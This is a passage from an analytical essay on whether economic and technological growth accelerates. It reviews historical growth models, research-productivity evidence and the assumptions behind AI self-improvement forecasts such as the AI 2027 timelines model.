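For more than 30 years, the forecast slightly underestimated world population. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But the formula gives 205 billion people for the start of 2026, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

The growth rate diverged from the formula much earlier. The formula requires growth to rise from 2.1% a year in 1980 to 2.7% in 1990, but actual growth in that decade was about 1.8%. It had already peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, as the economist David Roodman notes in a summary of his research for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy.

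The trend broke because people had fewer children. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) gives a worldwide average of 4.97 births per woman in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20. Von Foerster and colleagues had wanted to cut family size to just above two children, perhaps by taxing larger families, and expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. The world has come close to that family size without a worldwide scheme.

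### More people, more ideas, more people

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the long acceleration. In his simplest model, everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same however many people go on to use it. Twice as many people therefore make technology grow twice as fast. Kremer also assumes, following Malthus, that better technology leads to more people and leaves income per person unchanged. Population then grows in step with technology, which gives:

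P′/P = gP/(1 − α)

P is population, P′ is its growth per year, g is how inventive each person is, and α is how strongly output responds to extra labour when land is fixed. The growth rate is proportional to population, so this is the growth law from the first section with φ equal to 2. The model applies to the world as a whole and doesn't imply that more populous countries are richer, because countries can use each other's inventions.

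Kremer tested this on estimates going back a million years. Annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. He also found that among societies that had no contact with one another, those with more land, and so more people to begin with, had faster technological change. This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on a single worldwide trend, but there were few such societies, and larger land masses also had more plants and animals to domesticate.

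Kremer's fitted relationship implies population growth of about 4% in 2020, roughly four times the actual rate. His fuller model can explain the difference. Population can't adjust instantly, so incomes begin to rise once technology improves fast enough. Above some level of income, people have fewer children, partly because higher wages make the time spent raising them more costly. Kremer was writing 25 years after population growth peaked, so he was explaining a slowdown that had already begun.

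Kremer also considered whether technology could have accelerated by itself, with population growing only as a result. To match the historical record, technology's growth rate would have to rise with the cube of its level. Technology doubled after the Second World War, so it would then have grown eight times as fast, and nothing like that happened. If Kremer is right, the acceleration depended on a growing number of people. A forecaster who expects it to continue after population growth has slowed needs to identify something else that would drive it.

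### Hanson's three growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, explains the same history with a few jumps between steady rates. He used estimates of world output over two million years, mostly compiled by the economic historian Brad DeLong. In his preferred version, three exponential "modes" overlap:

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part |
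|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In this model, the change from hunting to farming is sharp because the two competed for land and labour. Farming and industry helped each other, so the change to industry is slow. This is why the economy could be doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, even though the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years.

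A simpler version of Hanson's model, the sum of four exponentials, had an average error of 1.8%. The best curve of von Foerster's type had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson's model has more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier.

Hanson's account gives no reason to adjust a forecast for acceleration within a growth mode, but a jump to a new mode would sharply raise the growth rate. Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next transition is similar, the world economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson gives the doubling time in days in the abstract of a later version.

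The timing of the next growth mode is much less certain. Hanson's estimates range from 1976 to 2120, depending on how he counts the growth within earlier modes. He has only two transitions between economic modes to work from, so he adds the evolution of animal brains as an earlier mode to get another comparison. But it is hard to see why the growth of brains before humans existed should help much in predicting the date of an economic transition.

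Hanson also tested the models using only data up to 1900. The four-exponential version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late.

Since then, that version has instead overestimated growth. Its published settings imply average growth of about 5.4% a year from 2000 to 2019, while Roodman's figures show output doubling over those 19 years, or 3.7% a year. DeLong's series includes an allowance for better products that adds about 0.7 points a year, which explains less than half of the gap.

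### Roodman's median date of 2047

Roodman returned to continuous acceleration but added chance, so that a plague or a lucky invention can shift everything that follows. In his model, world output y grows each year at a rate of

sy^B + δ + a random shock

The term sy^B is growth from reinvested output, and δ allows for depreciation. The growth rate is steady on average if B is zero and rises with the size of the economy if B is positive. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55. Ignoring depreciation and shocks, this means each doubling takes about 32% less time than the last. The acceleration is much stronger than in the AI 2027 curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

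The model gives odds of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite, though he had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible. The median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. This range covers only the error in estimating the median, not the wider spread of dates that chance produces within the model or the possibility that the model is wrong.

There is good evidence that Roodman's smooth curve toward a singularity in 2047 is wrong about recent growth. It has output growing by more than 6% a year in 2019, far above the actual rate. When he uses data only up to 2000, the median singularity date is 2031, so adding the next 19 years of data delays it by 16 years. If the economy were following the curve, new data should leave the date roughly unchanged.

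Roodman found the problem himself by fitting the model to the data before each date and comparing its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while every observation since 1990 was low. The industrial revolution was more sudden than his model predicts, and growth since then has been steadier. When he applied the same method to population alone, the median date for the singularity was 2175, about 150 years later than von Foerster's.

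He doesn't expect infinite output, because production needs energy and the supply from the sun and the earth's interior is limited. When he adds depletable natural resources to a related model, output takes off and then collapses to zero. He takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could grow enormously or collapse. He presents the forecast as a challenge to more detailed ones and doesn't think it should replace them.

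Roodman has a serious argument against assuming steady growth. In standard economic models, growth accelerates or dies away if every input, including technology and population, depends on output. It stays constant only if economists assume that some input grows at a fixed rate. Population is the most natural candidate, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. Economists therefore don't have a very good explanation for steady growth, which makes it harder to be confident that it will last, though this doesn't support any particular date for a singularity.

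### Early data and recent growth

All these curves depend on very uncertain historical estimates. Roodman assumes an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC, and he fills gaps in the data before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population. In the database he uses for error margins, the uncertainty in population is 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700.

These errors don't change the basic finding that growth accelerated. Population grew by about 0.0003% a year in the earliest period in Kremer's data and by 2% a year in the 1960s, a difference too large for any plausible error to explain. Kremer also notes that random errors would tend to hide the pattern he found. When Roodman raises or lowers all his output figures in line with their uncertainty, the median date only moves to 2043 or 2050.

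But that check makes every figure wrong in the same direction, so it doesn't test what happens if some early estimates are too high and others too low, which could change when growth appears to speed up. The data are therefore much better evidence that growth accelerated than that it accelerated smoothly. Even if the figures are accurate, they show long interruptions in the acceleration. In Kremer's table, population more than tripled between 1000 BC and the year 1, from 50 to 170 million, but reached only 265 million by the year 1000.

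Recent evidence is much more reliable and more damaging to the case for acceleration. DeLong puts population growth at 0.2% a year from 1500 to 1800, 0.6% in the 19th century, 0.9% from 1900 to 1950 and 1.9% from 1950 to 1975. It then fell to 1.6% for the rest of the century. Economic growth held up better, but AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that it also fell far behind the long-term accelerating trend over the last half-century.

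Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation, but the current one has a different cause. Kremer's table links several earlier pauses to the Mongol invasions, the Black Death and the wars of the 17th century, and population could recover once those ended. Today people have fewer children as they become richer, so further economic growth is unlikely to restore the old pattern.

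### Whether AI could replace the missing researchers

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that slower population growth cancelled the singularity but that AI could bring it back. In the past, a richer world supported more people, and some of them became inventors. Extra wealth no longer produces extra people, but if AI systems could do research, companies could turn money into researchers by buying more computers. In the SSC Podcast version (2019), Alexander calls the essay very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

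An extension of Kremer's model that Sandberg describes shows what this would require. Research there uses capital K as well as people L, and technology A grows by an amount proportional to

K^β × L^γ × A^θ

The exponents measure how much capital, people and existing technology contribute. If population is constant and people reinvest a fixed share of output, capital eventually grows in step with technology, so yearly progress becomes proportional to A^(β + θ). If β + θ is greater than 1, technology reaches infinity in finite time even without population growth.

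Computers are capital, so AI that can do research would raise β. This makes Alexander's reply coherent, but it doesn't establish that the sum will exceed 1. If each discovery makes the next one harder, θ could be low or negative. Research may also include steps that AI can't do, such as slow experiments, which would limit progress however many computers a company bought.

The economist William Nordhaus, who compiled the long record of computing described earlier, examined a broader version of this question in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). His answer depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, cheaper computers take over more and more of production, the owners of capital receive a growing share of income, and growth speeds up. Otherwise, the parts of the economy that computers can't improve limit growth in the rest.

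Nordhaus derived seven tests from this idea and applied them mainly to American data. Five failed. For example, productivity and wage growth should both have been speeding up, but neither was. The other two tests, including whether capital's share of income was rising, passed. But the changes were so slow that, on those trends, a singularity would not arrive until about the end of this century, and he concluded that it is not near.

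In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Across countries and periods, they found that it tends to rise by a constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. If so, its percentage growth rate slowly falls. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that the size of the yearly increase rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930. That looks more like Hanson's rare jumps than Roodman's continuous acceleration.

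Nordhaus's tests are a good check on the claim that computers had already started to speed up the whole economy. They are less useful for ruling out a sudden change, because a new technology can grow very fast for years before it is large enough to affect national statistics. In Hanson's illustration of the next transition, the new mode raises the world's growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous level in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Before a transition like that, economic data would give only a year or two of warning.

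## Research effort and diminishing returns

AI systems that can do research might replace the extra inventors that population growth used to supply, but that wouldn't automatically accelerate progress. Kurzweil is right that research tools improve over time, but researchers also tend to solve the easier problems first, so the remaining ones are harder. Progress speeds up only if better tools, alone or together with growing research effort, more than offset that added difficulty.

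Economists usually express this as an equation for the growth rate of a technology:

growth rate of A = constant × E^L × A^(−B)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip. E is research effort, including researchers and their equipment. L is the return to effort. If L is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. If L is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. B is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, after allowing for better tools. If B is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

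Kurzweil's model of computing in effect sets B at 0, as did the economist Paul Romer's influential 1990 model. If B is 0, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever, and doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles that rate. In the mid-1990s the economist Charles Jones objected that research effort had risen dramatically while productivity growth had stayed roughly constant, which points to a positive B. Romer agreed in 2018 that Jones was right, according to *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021).

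If B is positive, growth keeps slowing when effort is constant. Growth holds steady only if effort keeps growing, and A's growth rate then settles at L/B times the growth rate of effort. Researchers can therefore estimate L/B for a field with steady growth by dividing the growth rate of its technology by the growth rate of its research effort.

### What happens when effort doubles

Suppose L and B are both 1 and research effort in some field triples every year, so A also triples every year. The field then doubles its effort and keeps it at twice the planned level. The table sets A to 1 at the time of the doubling.

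| Years after the doubling | A with planned effort | A with doubled effort | Growth over the past year with doubled effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5-fold |
| 2 | 9 | 17 | 3.4-fold |
| 3 | 27 | 53 | 3.1-fold |
| 4 | 81 | 161 | 3.04-fold |

With these values of L and B, the growth rate of A is proportional to E/A, so doubling E immediately doubles the growth rate. A then rises faster than it would have otherwise, which gradually brings E/A and the growth rate back to their old values. After a few years, A is almost twice as high as it would have been and grows about as fast as it did before the doubling. For other values of L and B, the extra growth also fades, and A ends up 2^(L/B) times as high as it would have been.

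Doubling research effort changes dates less than most people would probably guess. It can't bring a milestone forward by more than the time that effort would have taken to double anyway, whatever L and B are, which is about seven and a half months in the example. If a forecaster expected a milestone in five years and then learned that research was going twice as fast, the equation would give a new forecast of about 4.4 years, while the forecaster might have cut it to two and a half. The AI 2027 forecasters later corrected their model for diminishing returns of this kind.

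### When AI does the research

Now suppose that effort grows in proportion to A instead of following a plan. This could happen if AI did all the research on AI software, because software that needs half as much computing power lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(L−B). Growth accelerates only if L is greater than B, or in other words if L/B exceeds 1. If L/B is exactly 1, growth stays exponential, and if L/B is lower, growth slows down. (This is the growth law from the first section again, with φ equal to 1 + L − B.)

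*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with a toy model. One AI system writes a research paper every month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same computers can run two systems. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, two systems take three months to write the next six papers, then four systems take four and a half months to write the next 18, and progress slows down. But if each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and in the model infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

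Ideas get harder to find in both versions, so diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration. Acceleration depends on whether each doubling needs more than twice as much work as the last. An L/B slightly above the threshold of 1 is enough for a noticeable effect. If L is 1, an L/B of about 1.18 makes each doubling 10% shorter than the one before, the same reduction as in AI 2027's time-horizon curve.

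### How much harder ideas have become

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity in many fields by dividing the growth rate of some output, such as crop yields, by the effective number of researchers working on it. They mostly estimated that number from spending on research and development (R&D), a method that gives more weight to better-paid researchers.

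The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but the effective number of researchers needed to sustain that rate rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in farming and in the whole economy. A critical article on the study, published in Asterisk magazine in 2025, gives the figures. Yields of major American crops grew by an average of 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the American economy, research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed. The researchers calculate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the economy growing at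 the same rate.

The results for medicine are less uniform. A summary by MIT Sloan reports that new drug approvals per unit of research fell by 3.5% a year. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved with the number of medical studies published. By this measure, research productivity has fallen since the 1970s by a factor of 1.2 if all studies are counted, or 4.8 if only clinical trials are. Productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so in some fields ideas may get easier to find for a while before they get harder.

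Falling research productivity shows that B is positive, but it doesn't show whether L/B is above or below 1. For crops, dividing growth in yields by growth in research effort gives an L/B of only 0.2 to 0.3. For chips, the same calculation gives about 5. Although chip research is the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, it has been far above the threshold of 1 for decades. Moore's law never became explosive, because transistors weren't a substitute for researchers. The number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold, while research effort rose only 18-fold.

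The estimate of 5 is probably somewhat too high. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates for computing hardware, about 5 to 7, and warn that these count gains from manufacturing experience and economies of scale as gains from research.

### Are percentages the right measure?

Guzey and colleagues object that the study's conclusion depends on what counts as an idea. If each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold over the same period. The two descriptions fit the transistor data equally well.

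Guzey and colleagues also show that Bloom and colleagues measured research output inconsistently. They used percentage growth for chips and crops, but years of life gained for medicine, because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues argue that if economists choose the unit that makes past progress look constant, any increase in the number of researchers will automatically look like a fall in their productivity.

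Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their paper says so. They focus on exponential growth because living standards in countries like the United States have grown exponentially for more than a century. They add that if a field needs exponentially growing effort to make even linear progress, exponential growth must be harder still.

This reply is good enough for the research equation, which is about percentage growth. But the critics are right that the study doesn't show researchers now have fewer good ideas, which is what many people took its title to mean.

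Guzey and colleagues argue more convincingly that progress on any single product may get harder while people keep inventing new kinds of product. Bloom himself has said that the real question is whether enough new fields appear. Only data on the whole economy can answer that, and for those data Bloom's study relies on total factor productivity. By that measure, Italy has made no technological progress since 1970, which is hard to believe.

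The Asterisk article suggests that the problem lies in markets. It reports research by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who found that the average American firm obtained about 50% more patents per dollar of R&D than in 1977, although the data are too noisy to confirm any increase. The number of patents per dollar that later inventors built on roughly tripled. If inventors are as productive as ever, perhaps better products now displace worse ones less easily. That may well explain part of the slowdown in the economy as a whole, but it can't explain the record of Moore's law, because the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on how well the chip sells. A steady number of patents per dollar is also compatible with a positive B if each patent brings a smaller percentage improvement than it used to.

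### Chollet's case for linear progress

The AI researcher François Chollet had made a more sweeping argument in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years in the 20th century. Yet he thinks science has advanced at a roughly constant pace. Physics, for example, may have advanced slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He concludes that discoveries become exponentially harder, so exponentially growing resources are only just enough to maintain that pace.

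Chollet supports this with a simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, each with the same amount of effort available, and choose the most valuable discoveries they can still make with it. On average, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

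Chollet describes the decline in each added researcher's contribution as exponential, but his figures don't fit that description. The contribution falls by 61% from the first researcher to the second and by only 21% from the second to the third. The simulation does show that early researchers take the best discoveries. But it assumes a fixed stock of discoveries, and Chollet acknowledges that progress would be proportional to effort if the stock were unlimited.

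Chollet then applies the idea to an AI system that improves itself. Each discovery helps the system make the next one faster, but is worth less than the one before by a constant factor. The system's total knowledge therefore approaches a limit, its speed levels off, and its rate of progress falls toward zero. This conclusion follows from the assumption that the total is limited. Chollet concedes that progress could be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make, so we can't tell from his argument whether AI would stall just above human ability or far beyond it. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect a limit just above human ability. They note that developers already train the largest AI systems with around 100 times as much computation as a human brain is roughly estimated to use from birth to adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

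Chollet says he has no data for his model, though he later added a note that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supplies some. His impression of linear progress also depends heavily on how progress is measured. He wrote that computers had become a million times faster since 1960 while libraries of algorithms were only a few times better. But Eth and Davidson cite a study in which the typical type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on very large problems. At that rate, efficiency would rise more than 200,000-fold in 50 years. Chollet may be right that people's understanding of algorithms grew slowly, but efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips.

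### Estimates for AI software

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI took over all research on AI software while the supply of computer chips stayed fixed. They estimate L/B by comparing how often software efficiency doubled with how often total research effort doubled. Most of their figures come from the research group Epoch AI. The table also includes values for chips and crops calculated from Bloom and colleagues' results.

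| Field | Estimated L/B |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Satisfiability solvers (logic problems) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Transistors per chip | about 5 |
| Crop yields | 0.2 to 0.3 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to modern AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, which is a poor measure of their skill or equipment. The estimate of 4 for algorithms in general is much less reliable, because it relies on growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

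Eth and Davidson think these figures for L/B could be up to twice as high once they include improvements developers make after the main training, such as fine-tuning. The figures could double again to account for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. This leads to a best guess of 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because the supply of chips is fixed in their scenario.

The doubling for later improvements has some support, since Anthropic has informally estimated that these improvements help language models about as much as better training algorithms do. There are good arguments for a cut to account for limited computing power, but its size is a fudge factor with no calculation behind it, and that size determines whether most of the range lies above the threshold.

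The need for computing power is also the main objection to their argument. All the software gains in the table happened while computers were getting better, and AI researchers need computers to run experiments. If growth in computing power caused much of the progress, dividing by growth in the number of researchers overstates L/B. Experiments do take up most of the computing. By one estimate, final training runs accounted for only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for R&D in 2024.

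Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. Small experiments can also sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, or focus on methods that need little computing power.

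These are plausible ways to reduce the problem, but newer evidence suggests that it is serious. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that the efficiency of training algorithms rose about 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements apparently help only when developers also use more computing power, and with a fixed supply of chips those gains would run out. Another study tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power in AI research, but its results were inconclusive.

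Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software explosion under their conditions at 30% to 60%, which seems reasonable if L/B could be well below or well above 1. Even if L/B is below 1, there could be a large burst of progress. Suppose the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month. If L/B is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold within the first year. If L/B is 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and just under 8 days.

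### The strength of the loop in 2026

Companies haven't fully automated AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback already is. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training computation. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1: the return to research (L/B), the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from better algorithms.

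They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Their estimate counts computing power for experiments as research effort, unlike the estimates based only on the number of researchers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research effort by at least the same factor, or about 15% per point.

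Cunningham and colleagues think the actual speed-up has been about 9% per point at most. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable speed-up. Anthropic's staff more recently reported a fourfold speed-up, which is 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. At that rate, the three quantities multiply to about 0.56. The reported speed-up would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

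The fourfold figure is very likely too high, because staff were judging their own work. It also measures speed on tasks that people do, but research depends on computing power too. Both problems make the loop weaker than 0.56.

But the return to research could be higher than 1. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, which counts every stage of training and finds that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the same 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak is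 therefore a reasonable best guess, but nobody outside the companies can check the inputs it depends on.

In a note about the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. It says the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect that link to be getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over the past two years probably understates the effect of the next point on the index.

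The loop could also strengthen and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples, since agents have so far mostly taken the low-hanging fruit. Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the computing power that process needs to zero, training would only become twice as efficient. Progress could be very fast while AI was improving that process, but a forecaster who extended the trend would badly overestimate later progress.

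A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress while other inputs grow. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in their theory but not in their calibration. If companies lacked the money to keep buying chips, any speedup would depend much more on the loop itself. To adjust a forecast for acceleration, a forecaster therefore needs to estimate how fast companies will add computing power and how much of the research AI will do, as well as L/B.

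## The two speed-up adjustments in the AI 2027 forecast

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario, includes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It also gives substantial weight to the idea that AI's time horizon would grow faster and faster even without that loop. Together, these adjustments shorten the wait for the forecast's main milestone by about 60% on Jurkovic's central estimates and 70% on Lifland's.

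The milestone is a superhuman coder. A company has one when 5% of its computing budget is enough to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. AI 2027 forecasts that AI will take over the rest of AI research soon afterward and far surpass people at every mental task within about a year.

### From 15 minutes to ten years

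The simpler of the two models extends the trend in time horizons measured by METR. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. The model stops at the horizon that each forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs.

Jurkovic put that horizon at 1.5 months of work and Lifland at ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real projects, but he raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and give clearer feedback. The people who set METR's human times also weren't top experts and often didn't know the code. In METR's own repositories, people new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as those who knew it. Lifland was very unsure about the adjustment, and his 80% range ran from one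 month to 1,200 years.

These times are in working hours, with 160 in a month and 2,000 in a year. Jurkovic's threshold is 240 hours, which is 960 times the starting horizon, or about 10 doublings. Lifland's is 20,000 hours, or about 16 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, AI reaches the first threshold after 45 months and the second after 73.

The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough and subtracts about one month because companies' internal systems are better than the public ones.

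### A doubling time that shrinks by 10%

The forecasters split their probability among three growth curves. Lifland gave 45% to a constant doubling time, 45% to a shrinking one and 10% to a lengthening one, and Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. In the shrinking case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes T₀, the second takes 0.9T₀, the third 0.81T₀, and so on. Adding up n doublings gives:

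total time = T₀(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = T₀(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total never exceeds T₀/0.1. With T₀ at 4.5 months, that limit is 45 months. Counting from April 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029.

The table applies the same formula to other rates, leaving out the four months for speed and cost.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
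|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 71 | 168 | never |
| The same | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% shorter | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% shorter | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 20% shorter | 20 | 22 | 22.5 |

The 10% rule shortens Jurkovic's wait by about a third and Lifland's by half. It also makes their disagreement about the threshold matter much less. Lifland's threshold is more than 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, which adds 29 months if the doubling time is constant but only eight months if it shrinks by 10% with each doubling. The size of the cut matters more than the threshold, because raising it from 5% to 20% shortens Lifland's wait from 51 months to 22.

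Lifland and Jurkovic gave an empirical and a conceptual reason for expecting the doubling time to shrink. They noted that horizons had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but warned that the recent figure came from few data points. They also argued that, for people, two-month tasks don't seem much harder than one-month tasks, while the difference in difficulty between one-day and two-day tasks is larger.

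The recent speed-up was also part of the reason the forecasters chose a starting doubling time of 4.5 months for the 80% horizon, when the doubling time over the whole period was about 7.5 months. The same few data points therefore support both a faster start and further acceleration, which is the double counting described in the first section. With a constant doubling time, starting at 7.5 months instead of 4.5 would lengthen Jurkovic's wait from 45 months to 74, a bigger change than the 10% rule makes.

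### AI assistance on the way to the milestone

The second adjustment allows for AI systems that speed up AI research before they can replace the programmers. Lifland and Jurkovic measured the distance to a superhuman coder in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Suppose the whole distance is P months and AI developers have covered p of them. In the published code, with Lifland's central estimates, the speed of algorithmic progress is:

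v = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^(p/P)

In Lifland's forecast, algorithmic progress starts at 1.1 times its 2024 speed and reaches 8.5 times that speed when the superhuman coder arrives. Jurkovic used 5.5 instead of 8.5. Both forecasters attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to growth in computing power, which AI assistance doesn't speed up. Overall progress therefore runs at (v + 1)/2 times the 2024 rate, where v is the speed of algorithmic progress relative to 2024. On Lifland's figures, overall progress rises from 1.05 to 4.75 times the 2024 rate.

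The simulation moves forward one day at a time. On the first day, developers make slightly more than a day's worth of progress, which raises the speed for the next day, and the gains compound until developers have covered the whole distance. This shortens any wait to 52% of its original length with Lifland's estimates and to 60% with Jurkovic's.

The next table shows each adjustment alone and both together. It includes the four months for speed and cost, but omits the in-house lead and a slowdown in investment and hiring that the forecasters expected around 2028 and 2029.

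| Adjustments applied | Months, Jurkovic's estimates | Months, Lifland's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49 | 77 |
| Shrinking doubling time only | 33 | 41 |
| Research speed-up only | 29 | 40 |
| Both | 20 | 21 |

The research speed-up moves the date at least as much as the 10% rule, which attracted more attention. The forecasters applied the speed-up to every growth curve, including the one they called exponential. On Lifland's figures, the doubling time in that case starts at about 4.3 months and falls to about one month by the time AI reaches the ten-year horizon. In a long critique of the forecast published in June 2025, the computational physicist titotal objected that this curve is also superexponential. The forecasters have since added a note that "exponential" describes the trend before any speed-up from AI research. So a reader who rejected the 10% rule and chose the exponential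 case would still have accepted a large adjustment for acceleration.

The 8.5 came from surveys and rough calculations, and Lifland's 80% range for it was 2.5 to 40. Using 2.5 shortens his unadjusted 77 months to 58, and using 40 shortens them to 27. Unlike the 10%, this number had a range in the simulation from the beginning.

Lifland put more weight on the forecast's second model, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts with the date when AI matches the best human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds time for abilities the test doesn't cover, such as handling very large codebases or working without feedback. The 10% rule matters less in this model because AI has fewer doublings left to make. But titotal found that removing the research speed-up still delays Lifland's median date by four years.

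The second model also contains a less obvious adjustment. The forecasters assumed that once AI reached top scores on RE-Bench, horizons would be doubling about every three months instead of every 4.5 months. They chose the lower figure partly because growth might be superexponential, but used it in the exponential runs too. titotal also pointed out that the simulation used dates that each forecaster had set by judgement, not the curve they had fitted to past RE-Bench scores.

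### How much depends on the 10%

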